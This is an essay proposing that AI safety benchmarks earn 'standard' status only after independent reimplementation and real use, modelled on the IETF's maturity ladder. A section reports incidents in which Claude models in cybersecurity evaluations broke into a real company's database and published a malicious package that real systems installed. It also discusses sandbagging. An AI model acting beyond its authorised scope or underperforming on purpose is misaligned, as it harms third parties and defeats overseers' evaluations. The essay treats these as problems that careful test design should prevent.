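# Requiring independent implementations and operational experience before an AI safety benchmark counts as a standard

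## The IETF standards ladder and the parts of an AI safety benchmark

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts, with a rule for scoring responses, used to judge whether an AI system might cause harm or help someone else cause it. A simple one might contain a few hundred dangerous requests and count how many the model refuses. Anyone can publish a benchmark, and outsiders often find it hard to tell a first attempt from one that has held up when people other than its makers used it.

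The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data, reserves its highest status, Internet Standard, for specifications that at least two groups have implemented separately. Their versions must work together, and people must have used them widely and successfully. The same rule might work for AI safety benchmarks. A benchmark would begin as a draft and become a standard only after a second team had built it from the written description and got matching results, and after real use had shown that it does its job.

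### The IETF and its documents

The IETF dates from 1986 and has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and by the organisation's own count more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a list discussion or attend a meeting. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time, and they settle questions by "rough consensus" instead of voting. The IETF cannot force anyone to adopt its standards. Equipment makers and network operators follow them because they want their products to work with everyone else's.

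The IETF's publications are called Requests for Comments (RFCs). The series began in April 1969 with a memo by Steve Crocker, and *Fifty Years of RFCs*, from the RFC Editor (the office that publishes the series), describes the early ones as proposals meant to start a conversation. RFCs now define, among other things, the encryption that protects web traffic. The RFC Editor explains that the text of an RFC never changes after publication, so anyone who wants to alter a specification has to publish another RFC. Many RFCs are not standards, and some only report experiments or provide information. An RFC number is therefore little evidence that a specification works, so the IETF uses a separate label for that, the maturity level.

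The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists of the IETF chair and the managers of the IETF's technical areas, decides whether to promote a specification to a higher level. A working group or an individual first sends it a recommendation. The IESG then announces a "last call", a period in which anyone may comment, and makes its decision afterward. In *The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026), which is still the basis of the rules, Bradner (1996) warned that there is "no algorithmic guarantee" of promotion. Even if a specification meets every written criterion, the IESG must still judge its technical quality, with the help of an independent review if necessary. Borrowing the IETF's rule for AI would therefore require a committee to make such judgments as well as a set of written criteria.

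### From three levels to two

Bradner's 1996 standards ladder had three levels. A specification entered as a Proposed Standard once it was generally stable, its designers had resolved the known design choices, and the community had reviewed it. Usually, no implementation was required. Bradner told implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature and advised against deploying them where a disruption would cause harm.

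The second rung, Draft Standard, required two independent implementations that came from different code bases and worked together, along with enough successful experience of running them. This applied to every option in the specification. Any feature that two implementations had not shown to work had to be removed before the document could move up. The top rung, Standard, required "significant implementation and successful operational experience" and a general belief that the protocol benefited the Internet. A specification had to spend at least six months on the first rung, and on the second at least four months or until the next IETF meeting, whichever came later.

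Dusseault and Sparks (2009), in *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports*, gave the fullest definition of independent implementations, which they said should come from different people at different organisations, using different code and different protocol libraries. They allowed exceptions where the evidence showed that success owed more to the quality of the protocol than to shared code or private understandings between the teams. They also reproduced a report they thought inadequate, which consisted entirely of a list of seven companies said to have implementations. It did not explain how anyone knew that the seven worked together, or whether anyone had asked the engineers which features gave them trouble. A list of laboratories that have run a given benchmark would have the same defect.

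Very few specifications climbed this ladder, and in 2011 the IETF shortened it. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, also known as RFC 6410, merged the upper two rungs into one, Internet Standard. Their reasoning was that the old process measured interoperability at one step and deployment at the next, although one observation could settle both. If implementations from different code bases are in wide use on the same network, and the network works, then they interoperate. A Proposed Standard now has to meet four criteria to become an Internet Standard:

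1. At least two independent implementations interoperate, and they have both widespread deployment and a record of successful operation.
2. No known error in the published text (an erratum, in IETF language) would make a new implementation fail to work with the existing ones.
3. The specification has no unused features that make it much harder to implement.
4. If implementers need patented or otherwise controlled technology, at least two of them have separately and successfully gone through the licensing process.

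The second criterion protects teams that are new to the specification. Two teams that have talked for years may have working products despite a faulty document, because each knows what the document was supposed to mean. A third team might discover the fault only when its product failed to work with theirs. The fourth criterion goes back to Bradner's rules. The IESG did not want to rule on whether a patent holder's terms were reasonable, so it looked at whether unrelated parties had implemented the technology. If they had, it presumed the terms were acceptable unless someone objected at last call.

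Housley and colleagues set a minimum last call of four weeks for this step and kept the six-month wait. They also removed two older requirements. One was a regular review of specifications that had stalled below the top level, which nobody had been carrying out. The other was a formal report on interoperability testing, which they dropped because they considered deployment and use sufficient proof. Dropping the report is harmless for protocols but causes problems for benchmarks.

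The IETF is now rewriting RFC 2026 to fold in three decades of amendments. The June 2026 draft, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), keeps all four criteria almost word for word, along with the four-week last call and the six-month minimum. This is weak evidence that the participants approve of the criteria, which would have survived regardless. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* pages, limits it to "narrow updates", and new process changes are out of scope according to IETF minutes from a November 2025 meeting.

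The rewrite also appears unfinished as of September. In July 2026 the IETF's document list showed the eleventh draft in working-group last call, a round of comment within the group that comes before the IESG's own. According to the minutes of a 23 July meeting (IETF, 2026), the editors were to produce another version. Salz and Bradner's slides for that meeting, *2026bis update* (2026), listed a further working-group last call after that, then the area director's review. The group's IETF mailing-list archive had no notice of IESG approval or of a new RFC up to 17 September. Until a new RFC appears, RFC 2026, as amended by RFC 6410, remains in force.

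### A refusal test in six parts

Suppose a team writes a test to find out whether a chatbot will help with dangerous requests. The test has six parts, and a second team would have to rebuild every one of them.

The prompts are requests, say 200 of them, for help with things like making a poison or breaking into a bank account. The harness is the software that sends each prompt to the model, collects the response and computes the score. It also determines how long to wait for a reply and what to record if none arrives. The scaffold is what lets the model act as an agent. It consists of standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, and the loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model before the next. In a plain refusal test, the scaffold may be just one line of instructions and a single turn. If the test asks the model to *carry out* a harmful task on a computer, the scaffold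 becomes a large part of the benchmark, because a model may refuse at the first step but comply at a later one.

The judge is the person, program or second model that decides whether a response was a refusal. The metric turns those decisions into a number, here the share of prompts refused. Finally, the reporting rule requires the team to give, along with that number, the exact version of the model, how many times it ran each prompt, the margin of error and how it handled blank responses.

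An invented example shows how much two implementations of the same benchmark can differ. Suppose two teams score the same 200 responses from one model. Of these, 165 are flat refusals, 15 are full answers, 12 apologize and then answer anyway, and 8 are blank because a filter cut them off. The first team's judge is a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", so it counts the 12 as refusals. Its harness counts the blanks as refusals too, which gives 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. The second team's judge is a language model that checks whether each response gave any real help, so it counts the 12 as failures. Its harness discards the blanks, which gives 165 out of 192, or 85.9%. Both teams could honestly say they had measured the refusal rate on the same 200 prompts, although the second team's failure rate is almost twice the first's (14.1% against 7.5%).

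*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. The benchmarks typically gave a single figure with no confidence interval. With 200 prompts and a refusal rate near 90%, random variation in the choice of prompts alone produces a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a reader without the interval may mistake noise for a difference between models. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

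Yu and colleagues also object that a raw refusal rate treats every kind of request as equally common. They propose multiplying the share of prompts that the model failed to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, taking refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to their inputs.

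| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Frequency given by Yu and colleagues | Frequency from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The first two rows agree and the last two do not. Swapping the prevalence figures for violence and sexual content reproduces the published results exactly, so somebody seems to have switched them, either in the table or in the calculation. The general point still holds, because categories with fairly similar refusal rates still differ by hundreds of times in estimated exposure. But in the published column violence is the largest exposure by a factor of nearly ten, while by the formula sexual content is the largest by a factor of about six.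 This is a small slip in a careful paper, and repeating the calculation from the written description was enough to find it. The IETF's second criterion is meant to catch this sort of error, since a new team working from the formula and the printed inputs would get different answers from the original team.

### Tests of capability, tendency and safeguards

Benchmarks labeled "safety" can measure quite different things. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get good performance out of it, for example whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A tendency test measures what the model does when it has several options, such as whether it admits a mistake that nobody has noticed. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold when someone tries to defeat them. Those protections include the training that makes the model refuse and any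 separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

A team that rebuilds a test faces different problems depending on whether it measures capability, safeguards or tendency. A low score on a capability test may only mean that the scaffold was poor, so the result is a lower bound, and a second team that gets a higher score may have done the job better. A safeguard test has the opposite bias, because a clumsy attacker makes any protection look strong, so the specification should include the attacker's skill and budget. A test of tendency should resemble the situations the model will meet in use rather than push for the highest or lowest score, and changing one line of the instructions may change what it measures.

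The refusal test can belong to any of these groups. With plain requests, it measures a tendency. It becomes a safeguard test if the same 200 requests are rewritten with tricks meant to get past the model's training (jailbreaks). If the judge also considers whether the answer would actually have helped a poisoner, the test measures capability as well. Yu and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the far stronger GPT-5, and remark that GPT-5 may be the less safe of the two because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A refusal rate would probably rank GPT-5 as safer, because GPT-2 had no training in refusal and would decline almost nothing, even though its advice on weapons would be useless.

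Bradner's rules require the writer of a technical specification to state its scope and purpose. Benchmark authors have no such duty, and Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly stated limits of this kind.

### What "interoperate" could mean for a test

Two mail servers interoperate if one can receive the messages the other sends. If their engineers have read the protocol differently, mail goes missing and somebody complains. Two implementations of a refusal test exchange nothing with each other; each just sends prompts to a model and prints a score. If one prints 93 and the other 86 for the same model, nothing breaks, and the difference can go unnoticed unless someone compares the two.

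The argument behind the 2011 reform does not carry over to AI safety benchmarks. Housley and colleagues could drop the interoperability report because people notice when a widely used protocol fails. But twenty laboratories could use a benchmark under one name for years, each with a slightly different judge, without noticing the differences. Wide use would show that the benchmark was popular, but not that the laboratories were running the same test. To establish that, somebody would have to compare their versions and write up the results, which is the work the IETF stopped requiring.

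The two definitions of "interoperable" in Bradner's RFC 2026 help a little. The list of terms at the back defines it as able to interoperate "over a data communications path", which excludes benchmarks. The passage on Draft Standards uses it to mean "functionally equivalent or interchangeable" parts of the system that uses them, a definition benchmarks can meet. Two versions of a refusal test would be interchangeable if a company deciding whether to release a model could use either and reach the same decision. The second definition was dropped along with the Draft Standard level. Salz and Bradner's January 2026 draft kept the first, but the terminology section of the June version no longer has it.

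Some IETF standards are languages or formats rather than network protocols, so they offer precedents too. Dusseault and Sparks described how people had tested them. For ABNF, a notation for protocol grammars, testers ran real examples from well-known RFCs through programs that check the notation. For Atom, a news feed format, a tester could open one sample feed in different programs and see whether they showed the same information. Dusseault and Sparks were less impressed by Litmus, an automated checker for the file-sharing protocol WebDAV, because it tried simple cases on servers and did not test real use. For standards that define measurements, they pointed to separate work that was still in progress at the time.

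The nearest precedent to a benchmark is the MIB module, a list of quantities that network equipment reports about itself. The IETF's test for a module was whether different implementations return the same values under similar conditions. A second implementation of a safety test would have to show roughly the same thing for refusal rates. Two programs that correctly read a router's counter at the same moment will get the same number, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so even a single harness run twice may produce different scores. Anyone who wants to apply the IETF's first criterion to a benchmark therefore has to decide how far apart two scores can be and still count as results of the same test.

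## Choosing the levels when most protocols never leave the first one

Anyone building a standards ladder for benchmarks has to decide how many levels it should have and what people may do with a benchmark at each one. The IETF's experience is a reason to keep the number small, because few of its specifications ever move up a level. Housley and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the "vast majority" of standards-track documents entered as Proposed Standards and never advanced. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, Bradner and Turner, 2014) reported that "most popular IETF protocols remain at Proposed Standard". *About RFCs*, the IETF's current guide to the series, includes a milder version of the same remark next to its definition of that level.

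### How few reach the top

The RFC Editor's *STD Index* (2026) listed 129 RFCs as Internet Standards on 19 August 2026. Some standards span several RFCs, so these make up 93 separate standards. EPC's *The race to standardise the internet*, a chart of the series' growth, shows about 9,900 RFCs in total, so about 1.3% are Internet Standards. That share understates how often candidates become Internet Standards, because many RFCs were never candidates. But even if only a third of all RFCs had been on the standards track, the share would be about 4%.

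The level is also a poor guide to how much people use a protocol. Internet Standards include TCP, which delivers data complete and in order; HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages; and IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses. They also include the Quote of the Day Protocol of 1983, which sends a short message to anyone who connects. TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, and QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, are still Proposed Standards, although the IETF lists them among the protocols behind services that billions of people use every day.

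Other essential protocols are still at a level that the IETF has abolished. BGP-4, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, is a Draft Standard. So are the original version of DHCP, which gives a device its address when it joins a network, and the current version of SMTP, which carries email. The 2011 reform closed the Draft Standard level but let existing documents keep the label until someone reclassified them. In 2025 the RFC Editor's *Official Internet Protocol Standards* still listed 76 of them. The RFC Editor's index also still lists the 1982 version of SMTP as an Internet Standard, one level above the 2008 version that superseded it, so anyone who chose between them by label would implement the wrong one. A benchmark body should therefore be slow to create a level, since the label may outlast the reasons for it.

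### What the 2011 reform did and did not change

Cutting the number of levels from three to two seems to have helped a little. Going by the dates in the RFC Editor's lists, nine specifications became full standards in the ten years before the reform, about one a year, and 33 in the nearly 15 years since, just over two a year. Some of the 33 might have become full standards under the old rules too. For comparison, the IETF counted 208 new RFCs in 2025 alone.

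The IESG can also promote a document by changing its label, without a new RFC. Since the reform it has done this for 15 RFCs, nine of them straight from Proposed Standard, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes*. The latest was RFC 7757, a method for translating between old and new Internet addresses. It became an Internet Standard in February 2026 after waiting ten years, though the rules required a wait of only six months. ASCII, the character code that RFC 20 described in 1969, became an Internet Standard in 2015. Such delays do little harm to a character code, but most AI benchmarks would be useless long before they were promoted.

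The reformers did not change the written requirements for Proposed Standard. They dropped a regular review that had not been carried out in practice. Bradner's 1996 rules required the IESG to review any specification that had spent two years below the top level, and to review it again every year after that. Housley and colleagues reported no ill effects from the lack of these reviews. Since the reform, no level has had a scheduled review.

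The review probably failed because a specification kept its status even if nobody reviewed it, and the IESG had newer documents to deal with. A benchmark body that promised annual reviews would be tempted to skip them too, with worse results, because an outdated benchmark keeps producing scores. With an expiry date, a benchmark would lose its status unless someone reviewed it.

### Why specifications stay where they are

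Promotion takes work and changes little for users. Somebody has to collect the evidence, deal with reported errors and answer objections during the last call, and afterwards the same products exchange the same data as before. Kolkman and colleagues say the community often sees no need for the upgrade because many Proposed Standards are already in wide use as stable protocols.

One rule does give the upper level a practical advantage. In their 2026 draft, Salz and Bradner repeat that a specification should not normally depend on another at a lower level, so promoting one document can allow the promotion of others that depend on it. The rule can also delay a specification that is ready for promotion but relies on one that is not.

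Meanwhile, reviewers made the first level harder to enter. In 1996 Bradner told implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature. By 2014, according to Kolkman and colleagues, candidates generally went through several reviews by people from other technical fields, including one for security, and many already had working implementations. They therefore rewrote the definition so that a Proposed Standard is now supposed to be good enough for companies to build products on and deploy, which more or less reverses the 1996 advice.

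The stricter entry review makes sense because reviewers will probably not get another chance to catch a document's mistakes. But the more they demand at entry, the less promotion can add, so fewer people seek it.

TLS 1.3, for example, had much of the evidence that an Internet Standard needs when it entered the standards track at the lowest level, or soon afterward. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, traced the history of 20 randomly chosen RFCs, including TLS 1.3. It went through 29 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018. In that time, working group members built and tested several implementations, researchers checked the design with formal methods, and trial deployments exposed problems that the group had to solve. Huitema found 21 implementations on the project's own list, and the major browsers had adopted the protocol.

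This thorough process is slow. The 20 documents in Huitema's sample took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months of working group discussion. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the rough timescale matters to anyone considering copying the process.

### Is the upper level dead weight?

Some people in the IETF would abolish the upper level. In *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents*, Carpenter (2026) argues that approving a Proposed Standard no longer differs in practice from promoting one to Internet Standard. He suggests a single level, called Internet Standard, and asks what harm it would do. He posted the draft to start a discussion, and the IETF has not adopted it.

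Carpenter objects to the second label, which he thinks gives people no information they need, but he would keep the evidence that promotion requires. Under his plan, the IESG could consider the four promotion criteria whenever a new document replaced or updated an old one. He would also require every standards-track draft to include a section on known implementations, which the RFC Editor would remove before publication.

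The argument for keeping the label is that it gives people a reason to tidy up a specification. Housley and colleagues hoped that promotion would bring lessons from real use back into the text and remove features nobody used. HTTP fits this account fairly well. When it became an Internet Standard in 2022, its main document replaced nine earlier RFCs, which left newcomers with far fewer texts to reconcile, though the editors might have done this anyway. The drawback is that when few protocols have the label, its absence means very little. TLS 1.3 has a lower label than the Quote of the Day Protocol, but a sensible engineer wouldn't conclude that it is less mature.

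Carpenter seems to have the stronger argument about protocols. The upper level adds little when reviewers are strict at the first level and users soon notice faults. Neither condition holds for AI benchmarks. If a benchmark were labeled a "proposed standard", a buyer or an official might take the label as a guarantee and never learn that it wasn't one.

A benchmark body could try to meet the first condition with a single level and a very demanding entry review. But if approval took three years and four months, the approved test would have been designed for models several generations old. In the meantime, people would use unlabeled tests, because they have to decide about new models every few months.

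The argument for a rare upper mark is stronger, but incomplete. If benchmarks reached the top level at the IETF's rate of 1.3% to 4%, about three to eight of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed would qualify. That might be enough for a few important decisions, but most decisions would rest on lower-level benchmarks. The lower levels therefore need explicit limits on their use, which the IETF's own lower level no longer has.

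The IETF's definitions of one-way delay and one-way loss, which describe how long data takes to cross a network and how much of it is lost, both became Internet Standards, the highest level, in 2016. But its Benchmarking Methodology Working Group, which designs performance tests for network equipment, publishes its methods as Informational RFCs, which are not on the standards track. Huitema notes that testing products have implemented one of these methods anyway. The group's work is the closest to AI benchmarking, and it has apparently managed without formal standard status, although its customers are mostly engineers who can judge a method for themselves.

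### Kwa's Benchmark Readiness Levels

*Benchmark Readiness Level*, a short online post by Thomas Kwa, already proposes a quite different set of levels. It is modeled on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which rate a technology from a basic principle at level 1 to equipment proven in flight at level 9. Kwa's levels rate how well anyone can measure properties that matter for AI safety, such as hacking ability or a tendency to pursue the wrong goals.

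| Level | Requirement, in brief | Kwa's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A theoretical reason to think the property matters for extreme risks | Competence as an adversary |
| 2 | A definition that researchers can apply to advanced AI | Speeding up AI research; misaligned goals |
| 3 | Observations in artificial settings, perhaps with badly flawed measurements | None |
| 4 | A benchmark, which may measure the wrong core skills | Hacking (CyBench) |
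| 5 | A documented, reproducible benchmark that measures roughly the right thing, up to superhuman performance | Software (HCAST++) |
| 6 | High validity, a portable implementation and results for many leading models | None |
| 7 | Extensive checks against real outcomes, and attempts to detect models that manipulate their scores | Knowledge (MMLU with fine-tuning) |
| 8 | Left blank | None |
| 9 | High validity outside the laboratory, even for a deceptive superintelligence | None |

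Kwa's levels describe the state of research on a property, whereas an IETF level describes the record of one specification, so a benchmark could do well on one scale and badly on the other. Suppose two teams independently built CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, and got matching scores, and dozens of laboratories then used it. That would be good evidence of the kind the IETF asks for, but if the exercises tested the wrong skills, Kwa would still leave hacking at level 4.

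The opposite can happen too, because none of Kwa's levels requires a second implementation. The portable implementation at level 6 is code that other people can run, and everyone who runs it will repeat any mistake in it. A property could therefore reach level 7 with only one team's program, without anyone trying to rebuild the test from its description.

Kwa's scale covers two matters that the IETF's criteria leave out. One is whether the test measures the right thing, which neither agreement between two teams nor wide use can establish. The other is sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. IETF engineers rarely have to consider this problem with routers, but the evidence for a dangerous-capability test has to address it.

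But nine levels are too many for a formal status, because someone would have to judge whether a benchmark had crossed each of the eight boundaries. Kwa left level 8 undefined and gave no example for level 9. He also did not say what a company or regulator could do at level 6 that it could not do at level 5. The scale works better as a map for researchers. Its examples put general knowledge at level 7 and hacking at level 4, so the more dangerous ability has the weaker measurement. Kwa offered the idea tentatively and ended by asking whether it was doomed.

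### An illustrative ladder with three levels

A simple test for adding a level is whether its additional evidence permits a decision that the level below does not. For benchmarks, unlike protocols, agreement between implementations and success in use are separate findings. Each finding marks a boundary between levels, which gives three levels. The scheme below is an illustration that no organization has adopted.

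| Level | Evidence | Decisions it may support |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A public specification of every part of the test; one working implementation; a clear statement of scope and known limits | Research, debugging and a developer's own monitoring. A worrying score is a reason to test further |
| Provisional | A second implementation, which another team built from the specification without the first team's code; a published comparison on several models, with a margin that both teams accepted in advance; no known error that would lead a third team to different scores | Comparisons between models, and release decisions that also draw on other evidence. A worrying score may delay a release, but a good score cannot justify one by itself |
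| Standard | At least a year of use by organizations that built neither implementation; a record of the decisions they based on it and what happened next; evidence that scores predict the harm or behavior in question, including checks for sandbagging where it could matter | A fixed threshold in a release policy or a contract, for the kinds of model and use within the stated scope |

The names are deliberate because the IETF's first label, "Proposed Standard", contains the word "standard", and a company could quote it truthfully while still misleading customers. "Draft" is harder to misread. The statement of limits follows a rule in Kolkman and colleagues that a Proposed Standard published with known weaknesses must describe them prominently, for example in its abstract or introduction.

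Most benchmarks that made any progress would probably stop at "provisional", since a year of outside use and a record of outcomes are hard to get. Whoever runs the scheme should therefore only permit uses at that level that would be acceptable even if a benchmark stayed there for good. This is why a good provisional score cannot clear a model by itself. The level also has to support some decisions that a draft benchmark can't. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to pay for a second implementation, and benchmarks would remain drafts, much as most IETF protocols never left the first level.

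Two further IETF rules would be worth borrowing. The IESG may require experience with working implementations before it grants even the first level to a specification that affects the core of the Internet. A benchmark body could likewise require a second implementation from the start for, say, a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The other rule concerns dependencies. If a benchmark relies on a separate AI model as its judge, it should stay a draft as long as the judge is one.

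In the invented example, two teams scored the same 200 responses and got refusal rates of 92.5% and 85.9%, so the refusal test would remain a draft. Its authors would have to add that an apology followed by an answer counts as a failure, and say what to do with blank responses. If the rule was to discard blanks, both teams would get 85.9%. For the test to become provisional, the teams would then have to run their versions again on several models and agree within the margin they had chosen. A low refusal rate could then delay a release while the developer investigated. To become a standard, the test would need a year of use elsewhere, and somebody would have to check whether the models with the highest refusal rates gave less help to people who meant harm.

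## Writing a specification that a second team can implement independently

For the refusal test to move from draft to provisional status, a second team must build it from a written description. Benchmark teams often publish a prompt file and a code repository instead. Outsiders can rerun the test with these, but the files and code are a poor basis for rebuilding it.

People outside the team can't tell from the code alone which behavior was intended. Suppose the first team's program counts blank responses as refusals. The team may have chosen this because it considers a filtered response safe, or it may never have thought about blanks. A second team risks reproducing a bug if it copies this behavior, or building a different test if it doesn't.

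Code also leaves out things that affect the score, such as the default settings of the company serving the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, explains in *Why benchmarking is hard* that choices about how to set up a test and how to access the model can change the result. The Decoder, a news site that covered this work, reported that four popular benchmark libraries used different prompts and settings even for GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions.

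Bradner's 1996 rules made the plain-text version of an Internet standard the definitive one, so it had to be complete without the other formats. A benchmark body would need a similar rule that if the text and code disagree, the code is wrong until somebody changes the text.

### What the text has to fix

Specification writers have little settled practice to copy. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent methods for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

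The specification should give the exact wording of every prompt, including the standing instructions, and state whether each prompt starts a new conversation. It should also fix the sampling settings, mainly temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If a provider doesn't let users set the temperature, the team needs a fallback rule.

The number of attempts per prompt can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model refuses each prompt nine times out of ten. If the harness sends every prompt once, the refusal rate will be about 90%. If it sends every prompt ten times and counts a refusal only when the model refuses all ten times, the rate will be about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power, assuming independent attempts). Both are reasonable measurements, the first for a casual user who asks once and the second for a persistent user who keeps trying.

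A specification for testing agents also needs to state which tools the model has, how many steps it may take, and how much time and text it may use. Even a memory limit can be ambiguous. Anthropic's engineering blog explains that the software that isolates a test program has two memory settings, the amount it reserves and the amount at which it kills the program. If they are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, uses a more lenient system. If a specification gave only one amount of memory, the second team would have to guess which setting it meant.

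NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agent tests out of its best-practice document because they raise further problems, including how to design the scaffold and set up the isolated environment. It referred evaluators to NIST's draft and to a protocol from METR, an independent evaluator.

For scoring, the team has to decide which part of the output the judge sees. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model might work out a recipe for a poison in its reasoning but decline to give it in its answer. The specification should also fix the judge's exact version and instructions. Refusals and crashes need their own labels, especially in capability tests. If a model declines a hacking task, or its machine runs out of memory, a score of zero makes the model look harmless even though the test hasn't measured what it can do.

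Finally, there are several ways to combine the results. Suppose a model refuses 144 of 150 prompts about fraud and 36 of 50 about poisons. The refusal rate over all prompts is 90%, but the average of the two categories' rates is 84%.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A specification for a hacking test also has to keep the model away from other people's computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. One outside partner had built all the tests. Each gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

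The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

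In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misaligned behavior. By September it had changed its mind, because the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and acted recklessly. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so a specification needs isolation rules on either view. These rules matter even more for a second implementation, because a new team will set up its own machines and may make its own mistakes.

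Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives outside testers guidance that would convert easily into rules for a specification. By default, the test environment should have no connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task is solvable, because an agent facing an impossible task may look for other routes. Every prompt should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment. A monitor should end any run that goes out of scope and alert a person.

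Two of these precautions, the statement of scope and the monitor, can affect the score. The statement of scope is part of the prompt, so two teams that word it differently would be running different tests. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A run that the monitor ends needs its own label, separate from failure, because breaking out of the environment is not evidence that a model lacks hacking ability.

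### A vague clause and a precise one

Many scoring rules could be as short as this one, which is invented:

> A language model judges whether each response is a refusal. The score is the refusal rate.

The two teams in the earlier example could both have followed this clause, even though they got 92.5% and 85.9% from the same 200 responses. A stricter version might use the IETF's capitalized keywords. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from if they have a good reason and understand the consequences.

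1. The harness MUST give the judge the prompt and the model's final answer. It MUST NOT give the judge the model's name or its reasoning.
2. The judge MUST label a response "help" if it contains any of the instructions, code or other information that the prompt asked for. This applies even if the information is wrong or comes with an apology. The judge MUST label every other response "refusal", except for blanks.
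3. If the provider returns an empty response, the harness MUST label it "blank" and MUST NOT send the prompt again. If nothing arrives within 120 seconds, the harness MUST try three more times and then label the item "error".
4. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of refusals and "help" labels together. The team MUST report the blanks and errors beside it. If these exceed 5% of all items, the team MUST NOT report a rate.
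5. Two people SHOULD label a random sample of 50 responses without seeing the judge's labels. A team that skips this step MUST explain why.

Under these rules both teams would report 85.9%. Clause 2 still leaves some doubtful cases, such as a response that names a poison but doesn't explain how to make it. Longer definitions won't resolve all of them, so the specification should include a set of borderline responses with their correct labels.

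### Separating the test from its use

The five clauses don't cover who should run the test or what score is good enough. Bradner made a similar separation between a technical specification, which describes a technology, and an applicability statement, which sets out when to use it. The applicability statement can fix values that the specification left open, and it makes the technology required, recommended or elective in a given setting. The labels "limited use" and "not recommended" are for technologies outside the standards track.

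An applicability statement for the refusal test might recommend it for English-language chatbots, set the number of attempts at ten, and advise against using it for agents. A regulator could write another statement with a stricter threshold for the same test. Changing the threshold in either statement would not alter the test, so old and new scores would remain comparable. Bradner allowed the specification and the applicability statement to share a document when convenient, but benchmark thresholds will probably change too often for that to be practical.

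### When the judge belongs to someone else

The IETF normally doesn't let a specification depend on less mature ones, and this rule also covers applicability statements. Under the 1996 version, an applicability statement that used a Draft Standard could not become a full Standard. Salz and Bradner's 2026 draft also normally rules out depending on specifications from outside the standards track, unless they come from another standards body.

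Many benchmarks depend on a judge model that runs only on its owner's computers, and the owner may withdraw it or change it without changing its name. The IETF allows a standard to refer to a particular version of a company's specification if the company meets the IETF's rules on intellectual property. If the document is hard to obtain, the IESG can ask for its publication as an Informational RFC. This works because people can still read a document after its owner has lost interest in it, but nobody outside a company can rerun its judge model to check an old score once the company has switched the model off.

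If applied strictly, the dependency rule would permanently keep any benchmark that names such a judge at the draft level, because no second team has built the judge from a description, and none could without the owner's cooperation.

Benchmark authors can avoid this by specifying the judge's task and leaving the choice of judge open. They would publish the labeling rules and a large set of human-labeled responses. Any judge that matched those labels closely enough would qualify, and it would have to qualify again whenever its owner changed it. The proprietary model would then be one of several implementations of the judge, and if it disappeared, users would have to replace it but could keep using the test.

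The specification has to limit each kind of labeling mistake separately, because two judges that meet the same accuracy requirement can still produce different refusal rates. Suppose 180 of 200 responses are refusals, so the true rate is 90%, and two judges each label 95% of the responses correctly. If one judge's ten mistakes are all helpful responses labeled as refusals, its measured refusal rate is 95%. If the other's ten mistakes are all refusals labeled as help, its measured rate is 85%.

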